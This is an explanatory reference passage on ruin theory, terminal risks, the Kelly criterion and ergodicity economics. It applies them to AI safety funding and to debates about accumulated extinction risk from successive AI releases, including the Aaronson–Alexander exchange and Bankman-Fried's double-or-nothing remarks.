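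Prevention can also make claims smaller, which economists call self-insurance, instead of rarer, which they call self-protection. *Self-protection and self-insurance for general risk models via a BSDE approach* (2025) gives the example of floods, where reinforcing levees is self-protection and moving buildings out of high-risk zones is self-insurance. In *Optimal Protective Investment in the Classical Risk Model* (Klinge and Schmeck, 2026), the insurer can adjust its spending on prevention as its surplus changes. If the spending affects only how often claims arrive, the best amount stays constant, which agrees with the one-source result. If it also affects their size, the best amount depends on the current surplus in a way that varies a good deal with the details of the model.

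### Why one huge claim can be the usual cause of ruin

Exponential claims are convenient to work with, but very large ones are extremely rare. If the average claim is 1, the chance that a single claim exceeds 20 is about two in a billion. Actuaries call such distributions light-tailed. Earthquakes, pandemics and some financial losses are better described by a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme claims are still rare but much more likely. In one example with the same average, the chance that a claim exceeds x is (1 + x/2)^(−3), so the chance of a claim above 20 is about 1 in 1,300.

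The difference changes how ruin happens. Suppose a loss of 100 would ruin the insurer. With the heavy-tailed distribution, the chance that a given claim exceeds 100 is about 1 in 130,000, while the chance that two given claims each exceed 50 is about 1 in 309 million, so the single large claim is more than 2,000 times as likely. Ruin usually comes from one huge claim, and the record looks normal until then. With exponential claims the two chances are equal, and because moderately bad claims can add up to a ruinous loss in a great many ways, ruin usually comes from an accumulation of them.

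Heavy tails also weaken the protection that a reserve provides. The average E[e^(RX)] in Lundberg's equation is infinite for every positive R, so there is no adjustment coefficient and no exponential ceiling on the ruin probability. For large reserves, the ruin probability in this example is roughly 5 × (1 + u/2)^(−2). Doubling the reserve from 100 to 200 therefore divides the ruin probability by about 4, compared with about 17 million if claims were exponential.

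Ruin is much less likely when losses are instead small, numerous and independent. If the insurer in the first example faced 20 claims a year averaging 0.05 each, instead of one claim of 1, its average costs would be the same but its ruin probability would fall from 15.7% to about three in a thousand trillion. *Exact solution of the ruin problem in the Cramér–Lundberg with proportional investments* (2026) finds something similar for an insurer that also invests its reserve. Making claims twenty times smaller and twenty times more frequent lowered the ruin probability by seventeen orders of magnitude under a conservative investment strategy. The reduction was only five orders of magnitude when ruin came mainly from the risky asset, because a fall in the asset affects the whole reserve at once and doesn't average out. In that model, ruin matters for solvency only when a single claim is a sizeable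 fraction of the reserve.

AI-assisted fraud resembles the small, numerous claims. Each case takes a tiny part of what society owns, and most cases don't trigger others. Under ruin theory alone, fraud prevention would therefore get very little of a safety budget, unless fraud drains enough income to noticeably raise the probability of ruin.

Independence is a strong assumption, however, because many AI products run on a handful of underlying models. One flaw or new attack technique could cause thousands of losses in the same week. Klinge and Schmeck (2026) prove that, for light-tailed claims, clustered arrivals raise the ruin probability once the reserve is large. A funder should therefore check whether frequent harms share a cause before treating them as safely spread out.

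### What the terms could stand for in AI

In *Optimal risk reduction and insurance for government infrastructure protection*, Yokomatsu and Pflug extend the model from insurers to governments. The reserve is the distance between a government's finances and the debt level at which they collapse, income is uncommitted revenue, and claims are the costs of rebuilding after disasters. The government can build embankments and dams and insure against the largest losses. It maximizes its expected resources while keeping the ruin probability below a fixed limit. Because insurance costs more than it pays out on average, the government should buy it only when that limit would otherwise be exceeded. In an example with data from Vanuatu, a Pacific island state that faces frequent cyclones and earthquakes, a small change in the mix of measures could raise the ruin probability sharply.

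For AI, the reserve would be whatever lets a society absorb harm and recover, such as spare hospital capacity, food stocks, backup power, savings and working institutions. Income would be the rate at which society rebuilds them, and claims would be harmful AI events of all sizes. Spending on prevention would be the safety budget. No outsider can insure humanity as a whole, so the available defences are larger reserves, smaller claims and rarer claims.

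If the analogy held, the rule on prevention would set an easy test. A society that gave up 1% of its income for prevention would lower its chance of ruin as long as the rate of claims fell by more than 1%. That would make Jones's figure of at least 1% of GDP a year look quite reasonable. But the test only shows that spending something beats spending nothing, and it assumes that prevention works equally well against every kind of claim. It also depends on three features of insurance that AI risk doesn't share:

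- An insurer's claims don't reduce next year's premiums. An attack that wrecks markets and public trust does reduce a society's ability to rebuild, and this is exactly how ruin happens on Kasirzadeh's accumulative path. The ordinary formula would understate that risk.
- The claim rate in the model stays fixed unless the insurer pays to lower it. AI systems are becoming more capable every few months, and both the rate and the size of the claims could rise with them, or fall if defences improve faster.
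- Money is interchangeable, and a society's reserves mostly aren't. A full granary is no help when people no longer believe official warnings.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same compound Poisson process to model losses from frontier AI, but putting numbers into it requires some idea of what could go wrong and how large the losses would be.

### A claim larger than any reserve

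The most serious problem for the model is human extinction, a claim that no reserve could cover. Heavy tails make very large claims more likely, but those claims are still finite, and a large enough reserve could cover them. The model can include extinction if it separates terminal claims, which end the process whenever they occur, from ordinary claims, which only reduce the surplus.

Suppose the insurer from the first example also faces a 0.1% chance each year of a terminal claim. Terminal claims alone then give a 9.5% chance of ruin within a century. With ordinary claims included, the total is about 24% with a reserve of 10, 12% with a reserve of 20 and 9.6% with a reserve of 40. (These totals are slightly too high because they include ordinary ruin after the century.) Raising the reserve from 10 to 20 halves the total, but raising it beyond 40 barely helps, because no reserve can bring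 the total below 9.5%. Halving the rate of terminal claims would lower that minimum to 4.9%.

So a funder who wants to reduce the probability of ruin has to separate projects that make a catastrophe less likely from those that limit its damage. Stockpiles, backup systems and emergency plans help a society survive a cyberattack or all but the worst pandemics. If losing control of advanced AI would be terminal, these measures would not help, and only work that makes it less likely would reduce the risk. Whether it would be terminal is a judgment. If some people could survive and rebuild, measures that limit the damage would still have some value. Work on present-day harms can also reduce a terminal risk, but only by lowering its rate. For example, better audits of current systems might make a later loss of control less likely.

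### Why every constant hazard ends in ruin

Terminal claims create a second difficulty, because they make the usual measure, the probability of ever reaching ruin, useless. If the yearly chance of a terminal claim is above zero and never shrinks, the claim will eventually come, whether that chance is 1% or 0.01%. The probability of ever reaching ruin is 100% in both cases, so a funder can't use it to see that the second world is far safer. Taleb and colleagues rely on the same fact when they treat ruin as inevitable wherever the risk is genuine.

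This conclusion doesn't normally apply to insurers because their surplus grows. Each successful year adds to the reserve and lowers the chance of going broke the next year, and the yearly chances add up to a finite total. This requires the insurer to keep the money. Gauchon and colleagues consider a company that pays its shareholders all surplus above a fixed level. That company is certain to go broke eventually, even though it is profitable on average. A society that used up all its gains and never became more resilient would be in a similar position, even without terminal claims.

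When risks are terminal, policies need another basis for comparison, and the simplest is the chance of catastrophe over a fixed period. Over a century, that chance is 63% at a constant hazard of 1% a year, 9.5% at 0.1%, and 1% at 0.01%. These differences are large enough to guide a budget. However, somebody has to pick the period, and the choice can determine which policy looks better. Suppose the hazard is 1% a year. One policy lowers it to 0.2% for ten years before it returns to 1%, while another lowers it to 0.8% permanently. The first policy is better over any period shorter than 40 years, and the second is better over any longer period.

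The alternative test is whether the yearly risks add up to a finite total, which makes it possible to survive indefinitely. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by 5% of its value each year, the total is 20% and the chance of ever suffering the catastrophe is about 18%, so indefinite survival is likely. This test favours policies that keep reducing the risk over policies that hold it at a low level, which seems right for a technology that people may live with for centuries.

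But testing whether the yearly risks have a finite total can mislead if taken literally. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. These risks have no finite total, so the catastrophe is certain eventually. Yet its chance within the first thousand years is only about 7%, less than the chance over a single century at a constant 0.1% a year. For a budget, the chance of catastrophe over a few decades to a century is probably a more useful test, and the finite-total test can then check that the policy isn't simply postponing the danger.

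### The Faust parameter and repeated releases

Accumulation also affects the limits people set on acceptable risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept for AI development to continue. He put his own at 2%. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) reports his reasoning that many other things threaten humanity anyway, and that the hope of AI protecting people from them justifies a risk of that size.

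In the terms of ruin theory, Aaronson would accept a one-off risk of ruin in exchange for a lower hazard afterwards. If other threats amount to 0.1% a year and AI would permanently halve them, this benefit would take roughly 40 years to offset a one-off 2% risk from AI. After that, humanity would be more likely to have survived than if it had never built AI. Häggström declines to name his own parameter, but he judges current risk levels to be well into double-digit percentages. At 20%, the same benefit would take nearly 450 years to offset the risk.

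Häggström warns mainly about using such a number one release at a time. If the head of OpenAI accepts a 2% chance of catastrophe for GPT-5, presumably the same limit applies to GPT-6 and GPT-7, and to each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. He points out that after a few dozen releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. The chance of surviving n releases is 0.98^n, which is 50.3% after 34 releases and 49.3% after 35, so the accumulated risk passes 50% at the 35th.

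This arithmetic treats every release as an independent gamble, which may be too pessimistic. Perhaps the 2% mostly reflects doubt about a single question, such as whether current training methods produce systems that would turn against people if they could. Then the risks overlap, and each harmless release is some evidence that the danger isn't real. If the overlap were complete, 35 releases would carry hardly more risk than one. But later systems are more capable than earlier ones, so a good record with weak systems offers limited reassurance about strong ones, and the risk per release could rise. The truth probably lies between these cases, but nobody has the data to say where.

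A regulator can avoid much of this problem by limiting the total risk instead of the risk of each release. To keep the combined risk of 35 independent releases at 2%, each could carry a risk of no more than about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700. Companies would then have to share the allowance, since any risk one company takes leaves less for the others. Häggström argues that developers should have to show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. A shared limit makes that demand much harder to meet, because a test that can barely distinguish a 2% risk from a 5% risk can't establish that a release is below 0.06%.

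## Sizing the bet with the Kelly criterion

The Kelly stake is the fraction of capital a bettor should wager to make their money grow fastest. Calculating it takes a few lines of algebra, but applying the rule to AI is much harder, whether to divide money among possible disasters or to decide how much of civilization to risk on the technology.

### The even-money bet

Suppose a bet pays one unit of profit for each unit staked. The bettor wins with probability p, loses with probability q = 1 − p, and stakes the same fraction f of current capital each time. A win multiplies capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses, in any order, a starting capital of V₀ has become

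V = V₀ × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and dividing by the number of bets gives the average growth per bet. Over a long run, the share of wins settles at p and the share of losses at q, so the growth rate approaches

g(f) = p log(1 + f) + q log(1 − f)

At the best stake the slope of this curve is zero, which means that p/(1 + f) = q/(1 − f). Multiplying out gives p − pf = q + qf, and since p + q = 1,

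f* = p − q

The curve bends downwards everywhere, so this is a maximum. If p is one half or less, the best stake is zero. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, derived the rule this way and wrote that the logarithm appears because logarithms add up over repeated bets, not because of how much the gambler values money.

With a 55% chance of winning, the best stake is 0.55 − 0.45, or 10% of capital. The table shows how different stakes affect a starting capital of 100 over 100 such bets. The middle outcome is 55 wins and 45 losses, and half of bettors do at least that well.

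| Stake each time | Growth rate per bet | Middle outcome | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.38% | 146 | 165 |
| 10% (Kelly) | 0.50% | 165 | 270 |
| 20% | −0.01% | 99 | 724 |
| 30% | −1.6% | 20 | 1,922 |
| 100% | Total loss | 0 | About 1.4 million |

The average keeps rising with the stake, while the middle outcome peaks at a stake of 10% and then collapses. In the last row, the whole average comes from the chance of winning all 100 bets, which is about 1 in 10^26. Staking too much is also worse than staking too little by the same factor. Half the Kelly amount gives up only a quarter of the growth, while double gives up all of it.

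### Long shots

If a win pays B units of profit for each unit staked, the same algebra gives

f* = (Bp − q)/B

Ziemba and MacLean's *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* describes the Kelly stake as the edge divided by the odds, where the edge is the average profit per unit staked. An even-money bet that wins 60% of the time and a three-to-one bet that wins 30% of the time both have an edge of 0.2. The Kelly stake is 20% of capital for the first but less than 7% for the second, because the long shot loses far more often.

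The formula can also be written as p − q/B, so the stake never exceeds p, the probability of winning, however large the prize. A bet with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning gets at most 0.1% of capital. Under the expected-value rule, a big enough prize would justify staking everything on it.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, discussed a bet of this kind on Twitter in 2020, two years before the exchange collapsed. Constantin quotes the thread in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*. The bet has a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake, and the bettor has $100,000. The Kelly stake is just under $10,000, but Bankman-Fried would have bet about $50,000. The odds are so generous that betting five times the Kelly stake would still grow the bettor's capital in the long run, though at well under half the best rate. The bettor would lose half their capital nine times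 out of ten.

### What the rule achieves and what it costs

Breiman showed rigorously in 1961 that, in the long run, maximizing the expected logarithm of capital is the best strategy both for reaching a distant target quickly and for ending up with a large fortune. Ziemba and MacLean summarise the result more strongly, saying that the ratio between the Kelly bettor's capital and that of anyone using an essentially different strategy grows without limit. Ethier (2016), in *The Kelly system maximizes median fortune*, adds that the rule gives the highest median outcome, as seen in the table.

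These statements are mostly about very long sequences of bets, and capital can fall sharply along the way. Under the Kelly stake, the average of 1/V stays constant from one bet to the next. In the example, 0.55/1.1 + 0.45/0.9 = 1. The reasoning behind Lundberg's ceiling on the probability of ruin therefore applies here too. When capital has fallen to half its starting level, 1/V has at least doubled, so the chance of it ever falling that far is at most 50%. Since each loss takes only a tenth of capital, the chance is also at least 45%, even for a bettor who knows the odds exactly and follows the rule perfectly.

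The Kelly stake can also be very large. If a bettor wins an even-money bet 99% of the time, the stake is 98% of capital. *On Kelly Betting* (Hsieh and Barmish, 2017) calculates that over 252 such bets, about a year of trading days, the bettor has a 92% chance of losing 98% of their capital at least once. Six wins in a row would more than recover the loss, but only if the bettor can keep betting with the remaining 2%. Ziemba (2016) lists these extremely large bets among the method's bad properties.

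Even professional investors who use the rule often stake much less than it recommends. Ziemba and MacLean describe an investment by the fund manager Mohnish Pabrai that had an 80% chance of at least doubling, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of wealth, but Pabrai invested 10%. Ziemba and MacLean suggest several good reasons for this, including other opportunities and the possibility that the probabilities were wrong.

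### Dividing capital among exclusive outcomes

A safety funder's problem looks more like a horse race than a coin toss, since the funder has several scenarios to consider and one budget to spread over them. Suppose exactly one horse will win, horse i wins with probability pᵢ, and the track returns αᵢ for each unit bet on the winner. The gambler divides all their capital among the horses in fractions bᵢ that add up to 1. If horse i wins, capital is multiplied by bᵢαᵢ, so the growth rate is

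Σ pᵢ log(bᵢαᵢ) = Σ pᵢ log bᵢ + Σ pᵢ log αᵢ

The gambler controls only the first sum. Moving a little capital from one horse to another raises that sum whenever the second horse has the higher ratio of pᵢ to bᵢ, so at the best division all these ratios are equal. Because the pᵢ and the bᵢ each add up to 1, bᵢ = pᵢ. The gambler ignores the odds and bets a fraction of capital on each horse equal to its chance of winning. Georgia Tech's lecture notes *Log-Optimality, Kelly Betting, and Universal Portfolios* (2026) prove the same result by showing that any other division reduces growth by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

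Suppose three horses have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the track returns three units for every unit bet on the winner. Equal bets on all three would return exactly the gambler's money whichever horse won. Betting 50%, 30% and 20% of capital makes it grow by about 7% a race. If the track instead returns two, four and four units, only the second horse has a positive edge, so an expected-value bettor would put everything on it. The Kelly bettor still bets 50%, 30% and 20%, because the money on the other two horses insures against the second one losing, and grows their capital by about 1% a race.

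Even at the racetrack, this result depends on the track keeping nothing for itself, so that a gambler can in effect hold money back by placing bets that cancel out. Kelly also solved the case where the track takes a cut, and there the odds matter again. If the track in the first example keeps 10%, so that each horse returns only 2.7, the best plan is to hold back 77% of capital, bet 21% on the favourite, a little over 1% on the second horse and nothing on the third. The small bet on the second horse loses money on average and is worth making only as insurance.

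### Funding AI scenarios in proportion to their probability

The derivation of proportional betting doesn't support using it as a rule for safety budgets. Under such a rule, a funder would list the AI scenarios, estimate the probability of each and divide the 100 units in the same proportions. This would be convenient, because every scenario would get something and nobody would have to estimate how much good the money would do.

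A horse race has one winner, but several AI harms can happen together. Suppose a funder considers AI-assisted fraud certain over the next decade, a major attack on infrastructure 40% likely, and an engineered pandemic and loss of control 5% likely each. These invented probabilities add up to 150%. If the funder divides a budget of 100 units in proportion to them, fraud gets 67 units, infrastructure 27 and each of the others about 3. If the funder then splits fraud into telephone scams and fake invoices, both certain, together they get 80 units and loss of control gets 2, although the risks themselves haven't changed. This can't happen in a horse race, because splitting an outcome also splits its probability. The funder could instead list complete futures that exclude one another, such as "fraud and a pandemic but no loss of control", but few projects would match a single item on such a list.

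Grants also don't pay out like bets. A bet on a horse pays if that horse wins, whereas control research is meant to stop its scenario from happening. If the research succeeds, the funder doesn't get back a multiple of the grant to give away next year. Kelly considered it essential to his theory that the bettor can reinvest profits and vary the amount staked. He also described a gambler whose wife lets him bet a dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected value.

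A grantmaker with a fixed annual budget is more like the man in Kelly's paper who can bet one dollar a week but can't reinvest his winnings than the gambler whose capital compounds. Kelly's paper therefore gives such a funder more reason to maximize expected value than to spread money in proportion to probability. The comparison is imperfect because the man's losses average out over many weeks, while extinction would leave no later bets to offset it. Some philanthropic money also compounds, such as an endowment's investments or perhaps a grant to train researchers who go on to train others.

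The third difference is that grants usually have diminishing returns, whereas the hundredth unit bet on a horse pays as much as the first if the bet doesn't move the odds. Constantin observes that an organisation's first hire is generally a higher priority than its hundredth, and that donors choose less wisely as their donations grow. This is a reason to spread money around, but in different proportions from the Kelly bets. Suppose that each doubling of spending on a scenario removes the same share kᵢ of the expected loss. (This can't hold all the way down to zero spending, but it may be roughly right over a useful range.) If the scenario has probability pᵢ and would cause a loss Lᵢ, the benefit of spending xᵢ on it grows as pᵢLᵢkᵢ log xᵢ, where the logarithm comes from the diminishing returns of grants rather than from betting. The algebra of the horse race then applies, and the best spending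 is proportional to pᵢ × Lᵢ × kᵢ.

Probability alone would be the right guide only if every scenario were equally harmful and equally easy to reduce. Suppose one scenario has a 2% chance of a loss of 1,000 and another has a 40% chance of a loss of 20. Splitting 100 units of spending in proportion to probability gives 5 to the first and 95 to the second. Splitting them in proportion to probability times loss gives 71 and 29. If each doubling of spending also removes five times as large a share of the second loss as of the first, the split becomes 33 and 67.

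### Civilization as the stake

People have used the Kelly criterion more in arguing about whether to develop powerful AI at all. In that argument, humanity is the bettor and everything it has is the capital.

The exchange began with Scott Aaronson, whose "Faust parameter" is the risk of extinction he would accept. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (March 2023), he separately estimated about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and at least as high a chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He concluded that research should go ahead "with extreme caution". Elsewhere he had pointed out that campaigners against nuclear power felt sure they were saving the world but left it more dependent on fossil fuels.

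Scott Alexander replied the same month in *Kelly Bets on Civilization*, an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He agreed that technology is a great bet and that a world without gasoline, refrigerants and medicines would be much worse. But he argued that a sensible gambler never stakes everything on one bet, however good, and that "pursuing a technology that could destroy the world is betting 100%." Alexander asked readers to imagine ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly. Society would probably suffer some accidents and end up rich. With ten technologies like AI at the same odds, there would be a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten went well and brought unimaginable abundance; otherwise everyone would die.

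The formula supports the central claim because the Kelly stake, p − q/B, is always below 100% if there is any chance of losing. At Aaronson's 2% risk, the stake would be at most 98% of civilization, even for an infinite prize. If the only options are to stake everything or nothing, the rule is to stake nothing. Taken literally, it would also forbid a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Alexander didn't go that far. He accepted that every technology carries some tiny risk of destroying the world, and argued that such risks need different treatment from ordinary ones.

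The figure of 1,023 in 1,024 depends on his even odds, which he chose for illustration. If each technology had a 2% chance of destroying humanity, humanity would survive ten of them with a probability of about 82%. The remaining 18% risk is still alarming, but it is far from near-certain extinction. Several readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that everything depends on the probability. One wrote that if the chance of a killer AI were one in a million, and the chance of civilization dying in a nuclear war were 10%, the AI risk should hardly affect the decision.

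Another reader argued that refusing a technology altogether is the real 100% bet, because refusal is absolute, whereas societies can pursue a technology by degrees, for example by building a few reactors while other people study what could go wrong. This is only partly right about the Kelly criterion. A gambler who declines a bet keeps their capital and can accept a similar bet later, so refusing for now is a gamble only if waiting is itself dangerous. Aaronson thinks it is. Even before AI, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, from nuclear war, runaway climate change or other causes, well above 2%. If both options carry some chance of total loss, both have an expected logarithm of minus infinity, so the Kelly criterion can't rank them, but they can still be ranked by their chances of survival.

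A related reply is that "AI research" is a million separate projects, each a small bet, including the chess program Stockfish and ChatGPT. On this view, the Kelly approach is to bet more as the bets turn out well. This is good advice for systems whose failures society can survive and learn from, but splitting a bet into stages doesn't reduce the stake. If humanity builds ten successive systems that each carry about a 0.2% chance of extinction, it still stakes everything each time, and the total risk is almost the same as that of a single system with a 2% chance. To reduce the stake, people would have to limit how much a failure could destroy.

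The Kelly formula also takes the odds as given, an objection that matters especially for a safety funder. A gambler can leave the casino, but a country or company that stops building AI can't make the others stop. That leaves the funder spending money to improve the odds, and the formula can't be used to value that improvement.

### Double or nothing with the Earth

The clearest case of staking everything comes from *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, a Conversations with Tyler podcast interview recorded in January 2022. The economist Tyler Cowen asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried wanted to assume that the new Earths were in universes that never interact, since people might otherwise have settled the second Earth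 anyway, in which case creating it would not double the value. On that assumption, he did not refuse to keep playing.

Each round has an expected value of 0.51 × 2, or 1.02 Earths. Over ten rounds that grows to 1.02^10, or about 1.22 Earths, so someone maximizing expected value would play. But the chance of winning all ten rounds and ending with 1,024 Earths is 0.51^10, or 0.12%, and any loss leaves nothing. After 20 rounds the expected value is nearly 1.5 Earths, and the chance of survival is about 1 in 700,000.

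Cowen asked whether this would lead to "nonexistence" through the St. Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle about a game with an infinite expected value that hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence." Both were right about the arithmetic. Constantin attributes the high average to outcomes with zero probability, but a reader of the essay pointed out that such outcomes would add nothing to an average. After ten rounds, the winning outcome has a small positive probability, and multiplying that probability by 1,024 gives the 1.22.

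With a 51% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 2% of the gambler's fortune. A gambler who bet that share each round would typically gain about 0.2% over ten rounds and need roughly 3,500 rounds to double the fortune, but no run of losses could take everything. Cowen's game doesn't let the player stake a small share. Each round stakes the whole Earth, so the best choice under the Kelly criterion is not to play.

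Bankman-Fried expressed similar views in private. According to a courtroom report in Marginal Revolution's *Blast from the past, SBF edition* (2023), Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm Alameda Research, testified that he talked about being willing to flip a coin and destroy the world if he lost, as long as a win would make it twice as good. With a fair coin and exactly twice the value, that bet only breaks even on average. Michigan Public (2023) reported that she also testified he would risk losing $10 million on a coin flip for the chance to win more than $10 million.

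The Kelly criterion distinguishes the two coin flips by the share of capital each one stakes. If a win on the second flip paid $11 million, the edge would be 5% and the Kelly stake 4.5% of capital, so the flip would suit anyone with at least $220 million and would be a cautious bet for a billionaire. The first flip would be too large for anyone, because it stakes everything.

Constantin argues that FTX took the kind of risks its founder advocated, for instance by borrowing against its own token, which was bound to go wrong if the token's price fell. The collapse is still a poor test of the mathematics, since Bankman-Fried was using customers' money fraudulently and they had never agreed to the bet. It also can't show that staking everything is a mistake for someone who wants the highest average outcome. Betting the Earth over ten rounds is a game with a fixed number of bets, and Kelly himself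 conceded that in such games the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke.

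## Choosing between growth, expected utility and survival as the goal

Kelly's concession raises the question of whether long-run growth is the right goal. The physicist Ole Peters and his colleagues argue that it is, for anyone with only one life in which to win or lose. Most economists who have replied to them think this goal suits only people with certain preferences. Humanity also has only one history, so the dispute matters to a safety funder.

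### The coin toss and its two averages

Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, use a gamble with the same odds as the fund described at the start of this reference. A player tosses a fair coin again and again, gaining 50% of current capital on heads and losing 40% on tails. The average gain is again 5% a round, but a head and a tail together lose 10%, so the typical player's capital shrinks by about 5% a round. Starting from 100, the results are:

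| Rounds | Average capital | Middle outcome | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 163 | 59 | 38% |
| 50 | 1,147 | 7 | 24% |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.5 | 14% |

Capital can be averaged over many players at a single moment or over one player's long career. A process is ergodic if these two averages are identical, according to the London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics* website. They differ for the player's capital, so it is non-ergodic, and Peters calls his research programme ergodicity economics.

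Peters and Gell-Mann advise maximizing the average gain when gains add up and the average change in the logarithm of wealth when they multiply. Gains add up if, for example, the player starts with a dollar and wins 50 cents or loses 40 cents on each toss, however much money is left. The average gain of 5 cents a round is then also what one player earns per round in the long run. Both rules maximize growth over time, and neither depends on how the player feels about risk. Their interpretation of the logarithm differs from that of Daniel Bernoulli, who introduced it in the eighteenth century to describe how people value money.

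The ordinary average also matters when players share their capital. Two players who toss separate coins and split their combined capital equally after every round still lose about 0.2% a round. Three players who do the same gain 1.6%, and a very large group would gain nearly 5%.

Some effective altruists have applied the argument to longtermist giving, or donations meant to benefit the far future. For example, a donor might fund laboratories that look for dangerous viruses so that vaccines can be ready in time. Each grant might have a high expected value, but a leak could start a pandemic. A donor who keeps expanding such work because every grant looks good on average could make extinction more likely. The argument appeals to these effective altruists because it seems to let them refuse such grants while still believing that every life counts equally.

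That appeal is partly an illusion, because a careful expected-value calculation already includes the chance of a leak and how that chance accumulates over many grants. If the expected value is still positive, a donor who counts every life equally has no reason to refuse. A donor who refuses anyway is giving the worst outcome more weight than it has in the expected value, which economists call risk aversion.

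### Samuelson's objection

Economists usually account for risk aversion with expected utility. They give each outcome a number for how good it is, called its utility, and average those numbers instead of the money. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, a person who maximizes expected utility will turn down some gambles that are profitable on average.

The economist Paul Samuelson opposed the growth goal for decades, including in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979). He accepted that after enough bets a Kelly bettor is almost sure to be ahead of anyone with an essentially different strategy. But he argued that this doesn't make the Kelly strategy best for people with different preferences, however long they play.

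Samuelson illustrated the point in letters to Ziemba with three investors saving for retirement. Each can divide savings between cash, which keeps its value, and a stock that either quadruples or falls to a quarter of its value each period, with equal chances. Tom's utility is the square root of wealth. Dick, the Kelly investor, has a utility equal to the logarithm of wealth. Harriet's is minus one divided by wealth, so she minds poverty most. The best share to hold in stock is 100% for Tom, 50% for Dick and two ninths, or about 22%, for Harriet.

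Suppose Dick persuades Harriet to copy his mix. His typically grows by 25% a period and hers by 18%, and after 100 periods his has about a 96% chance of being ahead. Yet by her own standard, Dick's mix is no better for Harriet than cash, because the average of one divided by capital never changes under the Kelly stake, and her expected utility is minus that average. She values her own mix as highly as a guaranteed gain of 11% a period, which would multiply her savings about 38,000 times over the 100 periods. Copying Dick is therefore a bigger mistake the longer she saves. The gap is so large because Dick's mix has a small chance of leaving her almost nothing, and she thinks no gain, however large, would make up for that risk.

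Ziemba, who defends Kelly investing, agrees with Samuelson that maximizing expected log wealth is best only for someone with logarithmic utility, and that even a long series of good bets can end badly. He cites a simulation in which an investor makes 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14% of the stake, and repeats the series 1,000 times. The Kelly bettor typically turned 1,000 into about 17,000, and the money grew more than a hundredfold in 166 of the runs. But 130 runs finished no higher than they started, and the worst left only 18. Staking half as much reduced the typical result to about 8,000 and the number of runs that made no profit to 46. Ziemba still considers the rule extremely valuable in many applications, especially for investors who make a great many similar bets.

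Ziemba also quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who identified what the two sides disagree about. If investors care about their final wealth, and value it in the same way however long the game lasts, the Kelly rule generally isn't best and doesn't approach the best result as the game gets longer. If they care about their growth rate, the Kelly rule does become best in the long run. For a civilization, the final state seems more important. People alive in 2100 will depend on the institutions, knowledge and safety that exist then, and how fast these grew will matter to them only because it affected what they have.

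Cherubini's *Betting Around the Clock Time Change and Long Term Model Risk* (2025) argues that the Kelly stake can be too large even for someone who wants growth. Returns in his model are still independent and identically distributed, but they follow a random clock, so some periods contain more market activity than others. For an even-money bet with a 53% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 6%. With a clock variance of 0.5, his formula lowers the best stake to about 4%, and the stake at which growth turns negative falls from about 12% to 8%. In a stock-market example, the best share to invest falls from 63.5% to between 37% and 46%.

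Kelly's result still holds, because Cherubini's growth rate is an average across possible clocks. The wealth of one investor making independent bets of this kind still grows fastest in the long run with the Kelly stake. For the clock in the 53% example, Cherubini's formula is the expected utility of someone more cautious than Dick. At a variance of 1, it becomes Harriet's expected utility, and growth falls to exactly zero at the Kelly stake. Cherubini calls this curious, but it is the same fact that makes Harriet indifferent between Dick's mix and cash. More usefully, he points out that someone has to estimate how the clock behaves, so even an investor who could wait forever wouldn't know what growth to expect.

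### Whether expected utility needs parallel universes

Peters rejects expected utility as well as plain expected value. In *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity* (2009), Peters describes the average over outcomes as an average over parallel universes and points out that people live in only one. In *The ergodicity problem in economics*, published in *Nature Physics*, Peters goes further and argues that economic theory as a whole assumes ergodicity without good reason.

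Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) answer in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that expected utility needs neither ergodicity nor parallel universes. It weighs the possible outcomes before anyone knows which will happen, as people do when they buy insurance. It can apply to a single decision by a single person, and nobody has to receive the average. Its usual justification is a set of consistency rules, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C.

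They also give a counterexample to ranking choices by growth rate. A person has $10,000 and must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. The first divides the money by 1,000 every round and is certain to leave less than half a cent. The second has a 1 in 10,000 chance each round of multiplying the money by 10^−200,000, which leaves practically nothing, and otherwise multiplies it by ten. The second process leaves $10 million with a probability above 99.9%. Yet the first has the higher growth rate, because the second's rare loss dominates the average logarithm.

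The journal printed Peters's (2020) *Reply to: Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem* directly after their article. An obvious defence of the growth rate is that it describes what happens over very many rounds, and the person in this example plays only three. Over 10,000 rounds the rare loss would probably happen, and avoiding the second process would be sensible. But this defence implies that the growth rate can be a terrible guide to a short game. Peters and Gell-Mann say that their methods aren't meant for a bet on a coin toss after which the player drops dead.

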